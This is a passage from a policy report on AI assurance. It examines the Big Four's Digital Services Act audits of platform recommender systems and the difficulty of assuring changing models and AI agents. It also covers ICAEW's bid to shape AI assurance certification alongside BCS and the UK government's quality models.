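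The auditors said much less about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos each user sees. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of opinions on the various rules for these systems were negative, and in the second round none were. But the rules mainly require a platform to disclose the main factors its system uses and to offer users some choice, including an option that doesn't rely on profiling them, so a platform can pass and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers. KPMG also found that many platforms gave too little detail about how they weighted the factors, and that none had controls that auditors could rely on without also testing the results.

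In its report on YouTube, EY expressly gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that doubts about an algorithm are a reason to test it. EY can fairly respond that it was hired to report on legal compliance, but the act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. It is hard to see how an auditor could judge that work properly without a view on how the recommender behaves.

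### Researchers' criticisms of the audits

Holznagel's other criticisms concern the audit criteria. For Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where the law was vague. For instance, Facebook defined acting "without undue delay" on complaints as acting within 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The law also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a child. Solarova and colleagues found that the Meta audits based this certainty on the user's stated age, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

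EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating the company, and that the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that allows an auditor to withhold a conclusion for this reason. FTI Consulting audited X's risk assessments during a similar investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out robustly and effectively.

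Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after a change in the user's settings and concluded that the settings had an effect, but didn't publish its size. It also reported that YouTube sorted children from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or an error rate. EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on these points. KPMG admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence to assess every change to TikTok's recommender system during the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. If this pattern is general, a platform may do better with an auditor who is less open about the limits of the work. However, the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures.

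They propose that auditors create simulated users, such as a child interested in dieting, and record what the platform shows them. This would test the algorithm's behaviour directly, without relying on the platform's own description of it, which can be wrong. In research they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

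KPMG's own analysis is the closest thing to a reply from the firms. In it, KPMG concedes that auditors disclosed their test methods inconsistently, and that the duties on risk are so open to interpretation that they need more official guidance. This has some merit, since EU rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no detailed thresholds. However, those rules don't stop an auditor from publishing an error rate.

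*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents available on 1 December 2026, when the third round was still incomplete. FTI Consulting had again failed Pornhub on protecting children and rejected the company's reasons for refusing to check ages across the site.

### Changing models and AI agents

KPMG's trouble with TikTok will be common in AI assurance. An ISAE 3000 report on controls usually covers a past period, but a recommender system may retrain on new data every day while its owner tests different versions on different users.

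This problem arises even with the lender's simpler model. The accountancy firm's report covers the year to 31 December, but the firm signs it in March. If the lender replaced the model in January, the bank receives an accurate report on the testing of a model the lender no longer uses.

AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or making payments without a person approving each step, are even harder to assure. An agent's behaviour depends on its underlying model, its instructions, the data it reads and the tools it can use, and different companies may control each of these. The lender could give the agent access to its payment system without changing the model, and last year's tests would not cover the new danger.

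In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). This brings ChatGPT under the EU's annual audit requirement, so the audit regime will soon have to deal with a fast-changing AI product.

One answer is to check more often. In ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025), Rachel Kirkham of MindBridge, which sells AI tools to auditors, says that Holistic AI audits MindBridge's algorithms every year and that the company now goes through the same process when it builds a new model. Frank De Jonghe, an EY partner, recommends deciding at the design stage which measurements to collect while a system runs, then tracking them through logs and dashboards.

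Practitioners could also give assurance on how a company handles changes to its models. The lender might adopt a rule that no new model goes live until it has passed a specified bias test, and the accountancy firm could report on whether the lender followed the rule for every update that year. Such a report would stay useful longer than one about a single version, provided the lender kept to the rule afterwards. The bank should still ask for the current model's latest test results.

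## Why does ICAEW want accountants to help lead, and does its case hold?

ICAEW wants to help design certification for AI assurance, alongside computing and academic bodies. Its case is good on ethics and assurance methods but weaker on technical skill, where accountants depend on other professions. The UK government gave the leading role to BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, and ICAEW is not listed as a core member of the group BCS leads.

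### ICAEW's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI can harm people, and buyers often can't judge a system for themselves, so somebody independent should check the riskiest uses.
2. Chartered accountants already have a code of ethics, standards for assurance work and a body that can discipline them.
3. These carry over to AI, because testing a claim against evidence is a similar job whatever the claim is about.
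4. ICAEW should therefore help design AI certification and the new profession.

Most of this appears in ICAEW's June 2023 response to the government's white paper on AI regulation. ICAEW complained that the government's principles covered fairness but left out integrity, competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all of which its own code covers. It also claimed that its members' assessment skills "can be readily extended to AI".

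ICAEW proposed that a new independent body should design and run an AI certification scheme. Companies with low-risk AI would assess themselves, and those with the highest-risk AI would need independent verification. The body could also certify the people doing the assessments. ICAEW wrote that it "can be part of the body", together with organisations such as BCS and the Alan Turing Institute. It also wanted "a key role" in a separate central function for managing AI risks, but again with others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society.

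The proposal went further than existing practice. A few weeks earlier, experts at a round table had failed to settle who should certify AI specialists, according to ICAEW's *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023). They also heard that nobody was yet assuring AI systems from end to end, and a risk advisory partner was nervous about the lack of clear standards.

ICAEW made a more practical suggestion in January 2025, when the government consulted on a self-assessment questionnaire for small businesses that use AI. Many of these businesses buy their AI and don't know what to ask the seller. ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) consultation* (2025) suggests that suppliers give customers third-party assurance reports, such as SOC reports, on how the suppliers manage AI. The vendor of the hiring software could then pay for one report and send it to every retailer that asked.

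This would save everyone time. But ICAEW itself warned that yes/no questions about processes could give businesses "a false sense of assurance", and a narrow SOC report could do the same. In 2023 ICAEW offered Cyber Essentials, the government-backed cyber security certificate, as a model for AI certification, but it later pointed out that only a tenth of organisations had heard of the certificate after ten years.

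In September 2025 Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, qualified the third step of the argument. She said ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI, but there was "a debate to be had" about whether it is sufficient and what else practitioners might need (ICAEW, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, 2025). She was right to be cautious, because there are few agreed criteria for AI.

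### How the Big Four take part

Mark Cankett of Deloitte chairs ICAEW's AI Assurance Working Group. Deloitte was also the partner of the July 2026 conference described in ICAEW's *AI Assurance Conference*. The programme included a lunch session with Deloitte's AI assurance experts and a session on AI supply chains led by Cankett and his colleague Richard Tedder. One question for that session was how a business can develop confidence in its suppliers, and Deloitte sells services to help with this.

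The other three firms had speakers too: Frank De Jonghe of EY, Matt Putt of PwC and Robert Smith of KPMG. Smith also represents KPMG on ICAEW's Risk & Regulatory Committee.

Much of this is ordinary sharing of expertise. Few people have assured an AI system, and a professional body that wants to learn how it's done has to ask them. The programme also included an adviser to Holistic AI, a specialist rival to the four firms, and speakers from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Singapore government and several universities. Still, a partner at Deloitte, which sells AI assurance, chairs the group that advises ICAEW on it, so the firm has a good opportunity to shape ICAEW's views.

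There is less reason to think that ICAEW or the firms have shaped government policy, though they do have access to officials. At the ICAEW conference, Mallowah was due to discuss the profession's future with Matthew Forshaw, a Turing Institute adviser on secondment to DSIT as its head of skills for AI assurance. ICAEW and DSIT also helped organise a forum at Imperial College London on designing assurance services, which Ralton describes in *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance*.

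It isn't clear that ICAEW's meetings with officials changed their minds. The UK government's 2025 roadmap cited BCS's call for a register of AI assurance professionals and didn't mention ICAEW. The roadmap does emphasise ethics, as ICAEW had wanted in 2023, but BCS says it reflects "long-standing recommendations" from BCS's own members, so this evidence doesn't show that ICAEW was responsible.

### Do accountants have the skills?

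An accountant can check whether the hiring software's vendor ran its bias test before every release, but only a statistician can judge whether the test used enough applications, or whether the model was using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity.

Senior accountants acknowledged at an ICAEW round table that their profession had a skills gap in AI generally, according to ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025). Cari Miller, founder of the US-based Center for Inclusive Change, told ICAEW's first AI assurance conference that anyone assessing a system's performance will "need to be a data scientist". She added that no university course teaches AI assurance.

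The main reply is that nobody has all the skills, so the work needs a mixed team. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the US Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees named technical knowledge, law and risk management as the essential skills, and generally preferred a team of specialists to one generalist. Some valued people with a risk management background partly because they understand the difference between preparing a client for an audit and carrying out the audit, a distinction accountants can reasonably claim to be good at making.

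The Big Four already have such teams. Avtar Benning, a director in Deloitte's AI assurance practice, has built and validated quantitative models and worked for the UK's banking regulator. De Jonghe of EY trained as a theoretical physicist. Neither man's biography in the conference programme mentions an accountancy qualification. The firms can answer the skills objection more easily than ICAEW can, because some of their technical ability comes from outside the profession it represents. The accountants on these teams contribute the method, the ethical rules and experience of forming conclusions that other people rely on.

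EY also trains its staff. Gareth James, an EY partner, told the 2025 conference about Client Zero, a programme in which the firm tries out AI on its own systems before offering it to clients. According to ICAEW, he thinks anyone who assures AI should have used AI systems and helped to build them. Client Zero gives some of this experience to staff who aren't developers. EY awards badges, from bronze to platinum, to people who complete its training.

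This is a sensible way to learn, but James gave no figures for how many assurance staff have taken part, and a customer can't easily compare an EY platinum badge with another firm's training. Research by the UK government and the Turing Institute found that AI auditors elsewhere mostly learn in-house too, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. A shared qualification would help buyers compare firms, which supports ICAEW's call for certification but doesn't show that accountants should design the qualification.

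ICAEW would have to improve its own skills too. In 2023 it told the government that its regulatory staff would need support in developing and accessing AI skills, including on the security of models, to supervise its existing areas, such as audit and insolvency. They would need more AI skills than that to inspect tests of AI systems.

Specialist companies such as Holistic AI start with the technical skills and have to build the rest. They compete with the Big Four for the same people. A speaker profile from techUK's *One year on* describes a manager at Holistic AI who previously validated and tested AI for financial services at PwC. Specialists such as BABL AI and ForHumanity have also begun to train and certify auditors through their own programmes, so accountants already have competition.

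The specialists have conflicts of interest too. Holistic AI sells products that help companies adopt AI, so it could face the same temptation as an accountancy firm to go easy on a customer. And if a specialist's staff belong to no professional body, there may be nobody outside the company who can discipline them. The best evidence would be a comparison of both kinds of firm testing the same system, but nobody seems to have published one.

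### Who gains from ICAEW's proposals?

ICAEW would gain influence and perhaps a new qualification to teach, and its members would gain work. In its January 2025 response, for example, ICAEW recommended more assurance reports and a role for chartered accountants in advising small businesses on the government's questionnaire.

Other bodies have similar interests. BCS leads the work on a new profession and could end up running its register. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify AI assurance professionals, many interviewees suggested their own organisations. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body to judge quality, the industry could be captured by people with other priorities. ICAEW's 2023 proposal offers some protection because several organisations would share control.

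Large firms might still benefit most from the detailed rules. One interviewee recalled reading the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act and wondering, "Are they trying to hand off a market to the Big 4". The interviewee thought only very large auditors could cope with the requirements and that the Big Four had largely won the market. The Big Four did nearly all of the first audits of social media platforms, which gives this view some support.

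The same could happen in the UK. If every provider of AI assurance had to keep detailed quality manuals, track conflicts of interest and pay for regular inspections, a firm with thousands of staff could spread the cost far more easily than a specialist with twenty. Some of these rules would be worth having anyway, but accountants shouldn't be the only people deciding which ones.

The firms' own mistakes with AI also weaken the claim that accountants' safeguards will carry over. The best-known example is Deloitte Australia's 2025 government report, which contained invented citations. In *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine *Accounting Today*, Germer (2026) cites recent failures of this kind at large firms as support for wider concerns about using AI in auditing.

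That report is weak evidence about Deloitte's work in London, and specialists also make mistakes. But a professional code and internal review are supposed to keep invented citations out of a report, and citations are much easier to check than a bias test. Outsiders found the invented ones because they could read the report. Many AI assurance reports will go only to the client, which may have nobody able to spot an error.

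### What ICAEW wants for sustainability assurance

Companies' reports on their emissions and other environmental matters raise many of the same questions about who should check them. ICAEW gives its views on checking these reports in more detail in *Developing an oversight regime for assurance of sustainability-related financial disclosures* (2025).

ICAEW agrees in principle that people from any profession should be able to do the work, under a new legal category separate from company auditors. But it wants everyone to meet "the same high bar" on ethics, independence, training and quality control, and to use ISSA 5000, whether or not the law requires the assurance. ISSA 5000 comes from the same international board that issues ISAE 3000. ICAEW wants registration to be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

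If ICAEW took the same position on AI, Holistic AI could compete with Deloitte, but both would work under rules that accountants largely developed. Deloitte already knows those rules and Holistic AI would have to learn them, so equal treatment would burden the specialist more. ICAEW would answer that assurance is a skill in itself, whatever the subject, and that buyers deserve the same protection from every provider. That is reasonable, but it depends on the standard suiting the subject. AI doesn't yet have a purpose-built standard, as sustainability does, and Mallowah has acknowledged that it may need one.

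ICAEW's warnings about a voluntary register for sustainability assurers also count against a purely voluntary scheme for AI, where the same problems are no less likely. ICAEW said that poor assurers could stay off the register and undercut the better ones, and that removal from it "will not deter bad actors".

The comparison also shows ICAEW giving way to a public regulator. It had begun to develop an interim register of sustainability assurers, but after talks with the government, the FRC took over the job. ICAEW welcomed this and shared what it had learned. ICAEW runs a register for probate work that includes firms outside its membership. It could in theory run a similar one for AI specialists, so its experience may be useful even if most AI assurers never become accountants.

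### The government's three models

In the September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of independent AI assurance.

| Model | Who or what earns the quality mark | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individuals, through certification or registration | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | It needs courses and qualifications that are still missing |
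| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Services become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and good methods are still emerging |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | A recognised body confirms the firm's competence | There are few suitable standards |

The government preferred professionalisation for now. It thought that the market was too immature to benefit fully from the other two options, and that it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body immediately. AI auditing could be the first specialism to get its own certificate, because it is more mature than the rest of the field.

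None of the three models would certify AI products. ICAEW had suggested quality marks for AI products and organisations in 2023, so the government took up only the part of its idea that concerned the people doing the checks. Accountancy bodies know how to run that kind of scheme, but BCS also knows how to run one.

### The consortium led by BCS

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS in June 2026, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The founding core members listed by BCS are:

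- BCS itself
- UKAS
- BSI
- NPL, which specialises in measurement
- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute
- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall.

ICAEW isn't on the list, and neither is the Turing Institute or any of the Big Four. The vice-chair, Sharon Gunn, has the letters FCA (fellow chartered accountant) after her name, but she represents BCS, where she is chief executive.

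ICAEW may have a smaller role in the consortium, as an observer or as a member of the Industry Advisory Group led by techUK. BCS doesn't name the observers and techUK doesn't name the group's members, so there is no public confirmation that ICAEW or any of the four firms has either role.

In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a list of the information that assurers need from clients. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on how to build the profession. In September 2026, techUK described the code, the framework and the information work as "underway". The consortium doesn't appear to have published a finished version of any of them by early December, although its first year runs until mid-2027.

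NPL now leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which should help with the shortage of agreed tests. The government planned to open an £11m fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but techUK's programme for its September event still referred to what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

Groves and colleagues found that experienced practitioners may see no need for an individual certificate, that buyers may not know which certificates to trust, and that training can go out of date as AI changes. They also concluded that any scheme needs a way to deal with malpractice, and two interviewees suggested that regulators should enforce it. The consortium has not yet announced who would investigate a registered assurer that broke its voluntary code.

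The paper recommends separate certification tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law. Accountants could then qualify to examine how a lender manages its models, and data scientists to test those models, without either needing the other's expertise. A buyer would still need to check that the team it hired had both qualifications.
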